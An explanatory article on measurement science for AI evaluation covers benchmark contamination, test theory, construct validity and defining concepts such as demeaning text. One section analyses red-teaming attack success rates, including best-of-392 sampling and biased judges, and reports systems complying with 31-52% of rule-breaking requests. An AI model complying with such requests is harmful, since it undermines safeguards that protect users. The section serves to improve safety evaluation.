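# Measurement science for AI evaluation and what it borrows from the social sciences

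## What does it mean to measure something about an AI system?

Measurement science for AI evaluation is the study of how to obtain trustworthy measurements of AI systems and what conclusions those measurements support. Its methods come largely from psychology, education research and political science, where researchers have spent decades measuring things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence, teaching quality and democracy. Developers, regulators and buyers of AI now want to measure qualities that also cannot be observed directly, such as how well a system reasons, how safe it is and how much harm its answers do.

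Most of the figures people cite about AI systems come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add the condition that a research community has adopted the dataset and scoring method as its shared standard.

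### A school mathematics test

GSM8K is one of the best-known benchmarks. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people, each of which takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic to solve. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) lists 7,473 of the problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

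In one problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Three of them drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. How many sodas remain? Usually, a program scores the system by comparing the last number in its answer with the answer key. The program gives no credit for the steps, so a system can be marked correct even if its reasoning is bad.

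The answer key can also be wrong. Tina's guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 sodas, which leaves 14, but the published solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the 22 and gets 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contained serious errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) later gave 300 of the test items to several AI models and inspected every item that at least one model missed by hand. They removed 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer to one more, although elsewhere in the paper they put GSM8K's error rate at about 5%.

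Suppose a system correctly answers 1,253 of the 1,319 items on a grade-school mathematics test. Its score of 95% describes its performance on one set of items on one occasion. Saying that the system can do grade-school mathematics is a claim about its ability, and the score is only evidence for that claim. The decision to let it mark children's homework also depends on how much harm a wrong mark would do and whether a teacher would catch it.

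Researchers can check how well a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who did not use language models, and matched them to the older GSM8k problems in number of steps and size of answer. People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

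Some AI models nonetheless did up to 8% worse on the new set. The likely cause is contamination, since GSM8K questions circulate on the internet and end up in developers' training data. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to show bigger drops, though the relationship was loose (r² = 0.36). The strongest models of mid-2024 hardly dropped, and Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. GSM8K scores therefore overstated some model families' ability to solve such problems, but the ability was real.

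### True score and error

Social scientists call an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning a construct. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from observable evidence, in this case a system's answers to test items. The strength of that inference depends on reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the score.

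Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate unreliability with a formula that American school districts use to rate teachers from their pupils' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year. A consistent formula could still be invalid, as a rating by shoe size would be. Validity is harder to establish than reliability. In Jacobs and Wallach's account, it is a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence and critical reasoning. It also depends on how the measure is used. GSM8K may be a fair way to compare the arithmetic of two small models but a poor way to choose a tutor for ten-year-olds.

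Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of mental tests, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

The true score T is the average that a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. The error E is the difference between the score on a given occasion and T. The theory assumes that E averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with T, so the variance of observed scores across a group is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from T. If the true scores of a group of AI systems have a variance of 90 and the errors a variance of 10, reliability is 0.9. AI systems produce a lot of this kind of error because, as Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, the same input can lead to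 different outputs.

Jacobs and Wallach write the same equation for a person's height. The angle of the ruler, the spacing of its marks and careless handling all add error, but the average of many readings approaches the person's real height if the ruler has no bias. They then consider heights reported on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging ten thousand profiles gives a precise figure that is too high.

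GSM8K has counterparts to both. Repeated runs average out the luck in a particular answer. A leaked question or a wrong answer key affects every run alike, so its effect becomes part of T, and repetition won't expose it. "True score" is therefore a slightly unfortunate name, because it means the stable part of a result on this test, which may differ from the construct the test's makers had in mind. Statisticians have finer models that divide the error among items, runs and raters, but they still need outside evidence to find out what the stable part consists of.

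### Measuring length and measuring democracy

Length measurements assign numbers that mirror physical relations between objects. When two rods lie side by side, the one that sticks out gets the larger number, and when they are laid end to end, their numbers add. Measurement theorists call this representational measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* remark that rods of the same length share a number, so the mapping is many-to-one. The physical relation also limits which arithmetic is meaningful. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness records only which materials scratch which others, so a mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4 but not necessarily twice as hard.

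Democracy has no physical standard like a measuring rod, so anyone who builds an index of it has to decide whether the idea covers only elections or also courts and a free press, and how much each should count. Reasonable people disagree about these choices, and their indices will rank countries differently. Such an index represents a contested idea that someone has defined for a particular purpose, which is called pragmatic measurement. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) describe this work in social science and medicine as having three stages: characterising the concept, choosing a way to represent it, and setting procedures that produce the values.

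Jacobs and Wallach's example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Income is the easiest proxy, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and small earnings too low. Proxies like this can harm people. American health systems have used models to pick patients for extra-care programmes, and many of those models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had had less access to care. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients flagged for extra care were Black.

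The difference between representational and pragmatic measurement is one of degree. Even measuring height requires decisions about hair and shoes, and about whether standing height matters for someone in a wheelchair. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) places that field's benchmarks along a continuum. It notes that a representational measure can be checked against physical reality, whereas a pragmatic measure has to be justified by its usefulness. One of the rival philosophical accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats all measurement as the coherent assignment of values to parameters in a model, which would make a ruler and an exam more alike as instruments.

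AI evaluations often report an uncontroversial quantity and a contested one in the same sentence. The number of correct answers on GSM8K is about as uncontroversial as a length, but "mathematical reasoning" is closer to a concept like democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) notes that education researchers contest the meaning of mathematical reasoning and that benchmark designers start from different ideas of it. MATH, a harder set of problems, was designed with problem-solving ability in mind, while FrontierMath was designed around what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A system could therefore improve on one and not the other without contradiction. The paper proposes separating four levels (the broad idea, an explicit definition, an instrument and the resulting numbers) so that people can argue about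 the definition before they argue about the test.

### Metrology, psychometrics and benchmarking

This work draws on three traditions. Metrology, the science of measurement in physics and engineering, contributes units, calibration and stated uncertainties, so that a kilogram is the same in every laboratory. AI evaluation has little of this. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the field as full of "largely incommensurable practices and incomparable results". GSM8K provides a small example. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same form of prompt, some of their GSM8K scores were lower than those the developers had published. They also had to raise the software's default limit on answer length, which cut some models off in the middle of their working.

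Psychometrics, the statistics of psychological and educational tests, contributes the idea of a latent variable, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly but estimate from the pattern of answers. It also supplies the theory of reliability and validity. It is unclear whether its assumptions hold for software. Small changes in a prompt can produce inconsistent results, which *AI Psychometrics* (2026) cites as a challenge to the field's basic principles.

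AI evaluation takes its habit of easy public comparison from machine learning. Computer buyers were already consulting results on standard tasks in 1962. In the 1980s, researchers on speech recognition and machine translation, with money from the American defence agency DARPA and data from IBM, adopted what they called the Common Task Framework, in which competitors attempted the same task using a public training set and a neutral referee scored their entries. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers who had seen new results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. The framework worked well partly because the tasks were narrow, so a speech recognition test measured more or less what users wanted the system to do.

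### How the call for a measurement science arose

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed joining these traditions before chatbots existed, in a "universal psychometrics" that would cover people, animals and machines. The current movement owes more to two papers that appeared in 2021. One, by Jacobs and Wallach, had circulated since 2019 and dealt with fairness in systems such as the health-care models above. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms came from a mismatch between a construct and the way someone had turned it into numbers. They thought computer scientists did not routinely look for such mismatches, and offered them social scientists' tools for doing so.

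Raji and colleagues criticised benchmarks that were presented as general. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has arbitrary rooms such as one for carrots. They saw the same arbitrariness in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a bundle of English-language tasks. Researchers took high scores on these as signs of progress toward "visual understanding" or "language understanding", but Raji and colleagues saw the tasks as samples of convenience, chosen from what the builders had available without a theory of the ability being measured. They still considered benchmarks useful for the narrower comparisons that the Common Task Framework had served.

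The spread of chatbots made the problem harder to avoid, because it is easy to make vague claims about a system that will attempt almost anything. In 2023 Wang and colleagues urged evaluators to start from constructs, as psychometrics does, and many papers followed. Wallach and colleagues argued for borrowing from the social sciences. Weidinger and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, called for a science of evaluation with testable theories and instruments that improve over time, citing car safety and drug regulation as examples to follow. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applied Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to the now common practice of using one language model to grade another.

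Supporters of the call disagree on some points. As its title indicates, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) rejects giving machines the exams and questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Wallach and colleagues also warn against naive transfer, and want to borrow the process of measurement but few of the existing tests. Not everyone thinks the call has been answered, since *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) still argues for "measurement before judgment".

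Wallach and colleagues report hearing the reply that current benchmarks more or less work despite their flaws. The GSM1k experiment gives this some support, since the leading models did about as well on problems they could not have seen as on the original benchmark. But the experiment tested only whether a system that solves these problems will solve others just like them, and the critics are worried about much broader claims.

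### Forecasts and decisions

People want measurements of AI mainly for two purposes. One is to forecast what systems will be able to do, and what will follow from it. In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model in several sizes on the GSM8K math problems, extended the trend, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to solve 80% of the test. That was about 57,000 times as many as their largest model, which had 175 billion. By June 2024 the best models were scoring above 95%, and nobody had built one with anywhere near 10^16 parameters. Cobbe and colleagues had called their extrapolation naive, and their paper gave a reason for caution, because training a second model to check solutions raised performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. The scores were sound enough for forecasting, but the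 forecast failed because it assumed that training methods would not change.

The other purpose is to make decisions. Weidinger and colleagues find that benchmark results are used in companies' criteria for releasing models, in marketing, in procurement guidelines and in public policy debates, although most benchmarks were created for research comparisons. People making decisions can need different measurements from researchers. Once leading models score about 95% on a test, researchers tend to regard it as "saturated", blame the remaining mistakes on faulty items and move on to something harder. Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty items from samples of fifteen such benchmarks and ran the leading models of January 2025 on the rest. On most of the fifteen, no model got everything right. Those few errors hardly matter to a researcher ranking the newest systems, but a hospital or bank considering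 using one would want to know about them.

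## How is a vague idea such as "reasoning" or "harm" made measurable?

A hospital that plans to use a chatbot may want to know how often it insults patients, but no answer key exists for that. Two people can disagree about whether the same reply is an insult because they define the word differently, just as they may disagree about what counts as a democracy. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), Adcock and Collier gave political scientists a way to separate disagreements about what a word means from disagreements about how well someone has measured it. Wallach and colleagues took the four levels they propose for AI from that framework.

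### Four levels

Adcock and Collier start from the background concept, the range of meanings that people associate with a word. (Political scientists tend to say "concept" where psychologists say "construct".) A researcher picks one of those meanings and writes an explicit definition of it, the systematized concept. The researcher then builds instruments, such as scoring rules or instructions for people who label texts, and uses them to produce measurements.

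Wallach and colleagues name four processes that link these levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application is the use of the instruments on data. During interrogation, people look for evidence that the definition, instruments and numbers are valid. Studies cited in *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) found that evaluation teams need several rounds to reconcile their idea of a concept with the scores given to particular outputs.

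Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the dominant party lost a presidential election and handed over power. A critic of the score might think the compilers misapplied their own definition, perhaps by overlooking unfair elections. Or the critic might think the definition is too narrow. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy by its procedures, but some scholars want to include social and economic outcomes. Better data on Mexico could settle only the disagreement about scoring. Adcock and Collier confine measurement validity to the scoring and treat the definition as a separate argument. Wallach and colleagues also separate the two debates, but they think evidence about validity should inform both.

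At any given time, a field shares a fairly stable set of meanings for a word, and researchers who define it outside that set will confuse or lose readers. Adcock and Collier advise researchers choosing among these meanings to defend their definition by its purpose instead of claiming that the word can mean only one thing. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether democracy reduces inequality has good reason to leave equality out of the definition of democracy, because including it would partly build in the answer.

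Scores can also expose a gap in a definition. Some elected governments in Central and South America had little authority over matters the armed forces controlled. These countries still scored high under definitions of democracy that mentioned only procedures such as free elections, so scholars added the condition that an elected government must have real power to govern. Adcock and Collier call this kind of change a "friendly amendment" because it brings the definition closer to what its users already had in mind.

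### Counting demeaning text

Wallach and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose makers want to know how much of its output demeans social groups. The makers first decide which groups to consider, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define demeaning text, and their definition might cover text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still apply this definition differently.

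To measure demeaning text, designers of an evaluation look for features that a reader can point to. They draw on social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology, where researchers often identify such text by particular linguistic patterns. Wallach and colleagues list five: equating a group with an animal, calling for its members to be treated like animals, equating the group with an object, describing it as having an object's qualities, and equating it with a disease or disorder. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how many times the pattern occurs in one output. The sum of the five indicators measures the extent of demeaning text in that output, and adding these sums across many outputs gives the total.

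A reply that equates older workers with worn-out machines twice and with a disease once would score 3. Because the score is a simple sum, each of those remarks counts as much as a call to treat disabled people like animals. Some people will object to this equal weighting, and they can do so without reading any code because the rule is part of the written definition.

Next, the makers decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, and members of the groups bring their own experience of such remarks. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably the cheapest but may need more training. All annotators need guidelines that define the concept and each pattern, with examples, counterexamples and descriptions of how the pattern looks in different contexts. A trial run then shows where the annotators disagree or find the guidelines ambiguous.

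What the total means also depends on which outputs the annotators read. If the makers want to know what a typical user is likely to see, they can sample replies at random from a period of ordinary use, provided that use is similar at other times. If they want material for building safeguards, they will learn more from conversations in which people tried to provoke the system.

Conversations with a chatbot that nobody has used yet are harder to sample. Its makers cannot simply feed it the messages that people sent to an older system, because what people type depends on the replies they receive. Many evaluators now simulate users instead, but they have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

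The last process is interrogation. A colleague might notice that none of the five patterns covers common slurs, and a disabled reader might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Both are gaps in the definition, so the makers would have to revise it and annotate again. An auditor might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the sum, which requires only a code fix. The makers should also consider the consequences of using the numbers. A filter that suppresses high-scoring replies could deny help to a disabled person who wants to write about insults they have received.

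Many AI researchers go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. The benchmarks' designers gave only a general definition of a stereotype and left crowdworkers to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as a stereotype. Workers may have decided this differently, so it is hard to say what the scores measure.

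### Mathematical reasoning and memorised text

In mathematics, more of the difficulty lies in the definition. If test makers define reasoning as getting the right final answer, a program can do the marking, as with GSM8K. They could instead define it as taking correct steps, or as reaching the answer without redundant steps, and REASONEVAL evaluates both. Someone then has to read the working, which brings back the questions about annotators and guidelines. Test makers must also say which problems the score is supposed to cover, such as word problems in English or the questions on one country's school-leaving exam.

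Wallach and colleagues find that most mathematics benchmarks only partly define what they measure, and usually mix that definition up with the choice of problems. This can hide faults. For example, other researchers have found that a model's success at arithmetic was related to how often the numbers appeared in its training data. If a team had written down that reasoning should work equally well with unfamiliar numbers, it would have known to check for this.

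Even comparing two pieces of text requires a definition of what counts as a match. Developers, courts and authors want to know how much of its training data a system repeats, because this affects disputes over privacy and copyright. To measure it, someone has to decide whether a match needs 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50, whether a translated passage counts, and whether to include text that the system produces only when someone deliberately tries to extract it.

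### Amounts, instances and populations

AI evaluators usually have to choose which cases to study and what to calculate, whereas political scientists often begin with a fixed set of cases, such as the world's countries. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends Adcock and Collier's framework. It writes every evaluation in the form "measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*". Each of these four terms needs its own definition, practical procedure and result.

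One example is ChatSearch, an imaginary conversational search engine. Testers have already shown that it can produce stereotypes, and its makers want to know how common they are. They need to measure an amount (prevalence) of a concept (stereotyping) in a set of instances (ChatSearch's replies) from a population (typical use). They still have to decide whether an instance is the reply alone or the reply together with the user's question. "Yes, that's true" is harmless by itself, but it may endorse a stereotype in the question.

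Sampling from the wrong population can make the estimate badly wrong even if stereotyping is well defined. Suppose 20% of replies to deliberate provocations contain a stereotype but only 0.2% of ordinary replies do, and provocations make up 1% of real use. If the makers draw half their sample from provocations, they will find stereotypes in about 10% of it, but the prevalence in real use is about 0.4%.

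That error is easy to correct if the makers have written down which population they mean and how they drew the sample, because they can then weight the two kinds of reply by their real frequency. Writing down the amount they want to measure also helps. Chouldechova and colleagues separate this quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, from the formula that estimates it from a sample. Evaluators can then use ordinary statistical tools, such as uncertainty intervals and tests of whether a difference could be due to chance. If the estimates are too unstable, the makers can change the sampling or clarify the annotation guidelines.

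Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge two large gaps in their guidance. They tell evaluators what to specify but not how to specify it, and they don't help evaluators decide what is worth measuring or what decision a result should inform.

### When two published rates cannot be compared

Developers often test a system by trying to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming, and then publish an attack success rate. This is roughly the share of harmful requests for which a judge, often another program, decides that the system misbehaved. People use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), to which several of the researchers behind the shared standard contributed, concludes that the evidence often fails to support such claims.

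Chouldechova and colleagues compare the rates to results from clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% of patients on the standard treatment, the new drug looks better. The figures would not support that claim if the 65% referred to two years and the 40% to three. Chouldechova and colleagues say rates can be compared when the quantities behind them are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and when each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity.

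One published comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. The 89% came from collecting 392 replies to each request, using a scoring program to pick the most promising one, and counting the request as a success if that reply qualified. The 31% came from collecting a single reply to each request. Because a model's replies vary, more tries make at least one success more likely. If every reply has a 1% chance of counting as a success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Both reported rates may be accurate, but the first measures how often the highest-scoring of 392 replies succeeds, and the second measures how often a single reply does.

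Uncertainty intervals would not reveal this problem, because it does not come from chance. Readers often can't detect it either, because, as Chouldechova and colleagues found, papers frequently describe the calculation ambiguously and omit it from the released code. Nobody can later recalculate the rate on a different basis unless the team kept very detailed records.

Rates can mislead even when two teams calculate them in the same way, because judges make mistakes. On average, the measured rate is:

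measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches × true rate) + (share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail on half of the requests. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet it gives system A an average failure rate of 46% and system B a rate of 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of A's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, while for B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. B looks more dangerous only because the judge flags its replies more readily. In a similar case with real systems, one team reported that its judges often mistook a particular safe response from Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers report the judge's error rates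 separately for each system.

A test of harmful behavior may include requests that don't belong in it. In one study, researchers gave several systems 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. When the researchers made no attempt to manipulate them, the systems complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests. But one request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten requests about political activities and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might do so in seven and would not in two. Some of the responses counted as rule-breaking were therefore acceptable answers.

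A precise definition would have helped here, but precision is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that someone could define misbehaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it almost perfectly without learning anything about safety.

### Objections to the framework

Wallach and colleagues answer six objections they have heard in conversation. One is that some developers already check their instruments against labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked as, say, demeaning or acceptable. Wallach and colleagues reply that this covers only a narrow part of validity. The judge in the red-teaming example would pass such a check with the same 80% accuracy on both systems and still make one look worse. The people who wrote the labels also had some definition in mind, and agreement with their labels can't show whether that definition was good.

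Wallach and colleagues respond to the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science by arguing that many of the concepts involved are social, because people use these systems for subjective, human tasks. This is convincing for demeaning text. It is less convincing for tasks where a machine can check success, such as whether a program runs or a formal proof is valid, although the argument applies again once someone treats the result as a measure of "software engineering" or "reasoning".

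Wallach and colleagues argue against settling for flawed evaluations, because AI is now widely used and many people already want standard ones. Their framework would standardise the steps of an evaluation, but two teams could follow every step, define "demeaning" differently and get results that can't be compared. Readers could at least see why from the teams' written definitions.

They accept that getting AI researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work, and they compare the framework to successful separations in computing. For instance, in the 1960s the designers of IBM's System/360 computers separated the machine's logical structure from its physical construction. But IBM could impose that separation on its own engineers, while AI companies, universities and regulators would each have to choose to adopt the framework.

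Their weakest answer is about how much effort the framework takes. They write that developers who already think about their assumptions shouldn't find it "a heavy lift". A year later, *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which Wallach co-wrote, described systematization as "cognitively demanding and resource-intensive". Both statements can be true only if those developers have already done most of the work of systematization.

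### What a definition costs

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce the effort involved. They had OpenAI's o3 model draft two structured definitions each of "hate-based rhetoric" and "digital empathy", one from a single prompt and one using a chain of AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts and repeatedly revised the result. They also converted definitions from published papers into the same format, and for each concept an expert scored all three versions from 1 to 5.

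All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity, but the AI drafts scored higher than the published definition on how easy they were to apply (2 against 1) and how finely they distinguished cases (3 against 1). For digital empathy, the single-prompt draft scored 4 for clarity and the draft from the chain of agents scored 1, though the chain left a record of its reasoning. The AI drafts also had some odd faults. One put non-binary people under both "gender" and "gender identity", and another reduced emotional support to a search for phrases such as "here for you".

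The comparison with published definitions is a little unfair, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, because those definitions were not written for this format. Only two experts took part, both co-authors, and each spent about 15 hours just assessing the versions of one concept. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts lead to better labels or whether evaluators find the work easier with them. They recommend the drafts as a starting point for people who would otherwise skip the definition, which is about as much as their evidence supports.

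Skipping the definition causes problems later. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) describes careful definition from the outset as the "gold standard", but hundreds of fairness benchmarks are already in circulation. Its recommended repairs include stating which harm each benchmark measures and giving more test items to harms that are more likely or more severe. These repairs are possible when the test items still exist, but a badly recorded red-teaming experiment may have to be rerun.

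### Who decides

Much of the result depends on who writes the definition. Agarwal and colleagues labelled the same texts using each version of a concept's definition and calculated how well the labels from one version predicted those from another. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no better than knowing how common each label was. Scores ranged from about 0.35 to 0.5 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. The low empathy scores are partly due to format, since the published definition used rating scales and the AI drafts used categories.

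Wallach and colleagues argue that a separate definition stage lets people who could never inspect a classifier take part. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tried this with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, they discussed pictures of objects that matter to their communities, including a guide cane, a drum and a racing boat, and explained what made a picture right or wrong. The researchers turned their answers into lists of yes-or-no criteria. A picture counted as culturally appropriate only if it met every criterion on the list.

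The participants knew things that OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. When the researchers asked it for criteria, its list required a braille notetaker to have a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Its criteria for a Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were close to the participants'. Participants also expressed preferences that knowledge alone could not have supplied. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard because it emphasises touch.

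Participants also disagreed on a third of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues responded by leaving out the most contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this was a value judgement and that it could favour the dominant view within a community. The researchers also chose the communities and the objects, and decided that a picture must meet every criterion. The finished criteria matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but this is weak evidence because the criteria came from the workshop discussions.

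GPT-4o missed some of what the participants wanted when Johnson and colleagues had it apply the criteria to 300 new pictures. Depending on the object, its overall verdicts matched a human annotator's on 78% to 88% of the pictures. It agreed with the annotator 98% of the time on the colour of a cane, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille was valid. The annotator accepted none of the 50 pictures of Kerala's racing boat, while the model accepted 17% of them.

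A company cannot hold workshops for every community its system depicts, since there are thousands. Johnson and colleagues suggest first asking community members to check an AI-written list of what they want from pictures, and holding workshops only where the list is badly wrong. They also warn against reusing a list elsewhere, since blind people in Tanzania might want different things from a picture of a guide cane. Political scientists have compared countries despite such differences. One study of political participation that Adcock and Collier describe counted party membership in four countries but campaign work in the United States, where belonging to a party means something different. The researchers could do this because they had first decided what they meant by participation.

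## What counts as evidence that a test measures what it claims?

A written definition settles what evaluators mean by a word, but they still have to show that their scores reflect that meaning. Suppose a developer says, "This model reasons well about mathematics, because it scored 90% on test T." Test T, which is imaginary, has 200 word problems in English, each with a numerical answer that a program marks. As with GSM8K, the score is only evidence of the ability, so the developer has to justify inferring the ability from the score.

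Psychologists used to validate a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, an outcome they could observe and cared about. An employer may not care how well people handle blocks, but can still use a block test if the scores predict good work. This doesn't work for traits such as anxiety, because no single outcome defines them. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what researchers should investigate before publishing a test, and it introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by committee members Cronbach and Meehl, then explained how to establish it.

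### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) That result is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imaginary results, in which X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations are evidence against the ambition explanation, because ambition should correlate with both social class and career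 aims.

They call this web of expected relations a nomological network ("nomological" means lawlike). Its links can join observable things to one another, constructs to observable things, or constructs to other constructs. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and some of the links must lead to something observable.

For mathematical reasoning, the network might include several predictions. A model that reasons well should still solve a problem after its names and numbers change. It should notice a mistake in a proof. It should also improve more from extra training in mathematics than from extra training in poetry. The developer can test each prediction, and each one that holds makes the score of 90% better evidence of reasoning. Varied predictions provide stronger evidence than similar ones, so a second set of word problems would add little. AI developers have to improvise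 such lists for now because nobody has worked out an explicit network for the constructs people want to measure in AI (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

Suppose the model that scored 90% on T can't find mistakes in proofs. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction like this. T may not measure reasoning, the theory may be wrong because finding mistakes is a separate skill, or the experiment may have been faulty, for instance because a length limit cut off the model's answers. The developer can revise the theory but then has to test the new version on fresh data, because otherwise any result could be explained away.

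People who define a construct differently will interpret the same evidence differently. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, so results that convince the first that a test measures aggressiveness may not convince the second.

They also argue that a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but that it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores. The same holds for a model trained on problems like those in T. New problems, such as those in GSM1k, give evaluators one way to tell the two cases apart.

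### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Scores on two tests can agree because the tests use the same method, even if they measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that both affect the score. For example, a model might do well on a mathematics test with short written answers partly because it is good at giving short answers in the expected format.

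Campbell and Fiske propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the measures with one another. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent evidence), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant evidence).

The figures in this table are invented. They describe 50 imaginary AI models that took T and a short-answer quiz on historical facts. Mathematicians and historians also interviewed each model and rated its mathematical reasoning and its knowledge of history. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

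| Invented correlations | Maths, short answers (T) | History, short answers | Maths, interview | History, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, short answers (T) | (0.92) | | | |
| History, short answers | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Maths, interview | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| History, interview | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.50 | (0.84) |

T correlates 0.70 with the mathematics interviews, which is convergent evidence. It correlates only 0.28 with the history interviews, which share neither its subject nor its method, and 0.55 with the history quiz, which shares its method. These lower correlations are discriminant evidence. If T correlated 0.85 with the history quiz and 0.40 with the mathematics interviews, it would mostly reflect something short-answer tests have in common. Campbell and Fiske also want the pattern of correlations among traits to be the same whichever method is used, but checking this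 takes at least three traits.

Cronbach and Meehl show how to turn such figures into rough limits. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. If we define mathematical reasoning as independent of factual knowledge, the correlation of 0.55 implies that at least 0.55², or 30%, of the consistent variation in T scores comes from something other than reasoning. If the interviews are a fair measure of reasoning, the correlation of 0.70 suggests that at least 0.70², or 49%, comes from reasoning. Reasoning's share would then lie between 49% and 70%. The lower limit is tentative, because T and the interviews could also share something irrelevant, such as a need to understand English well.

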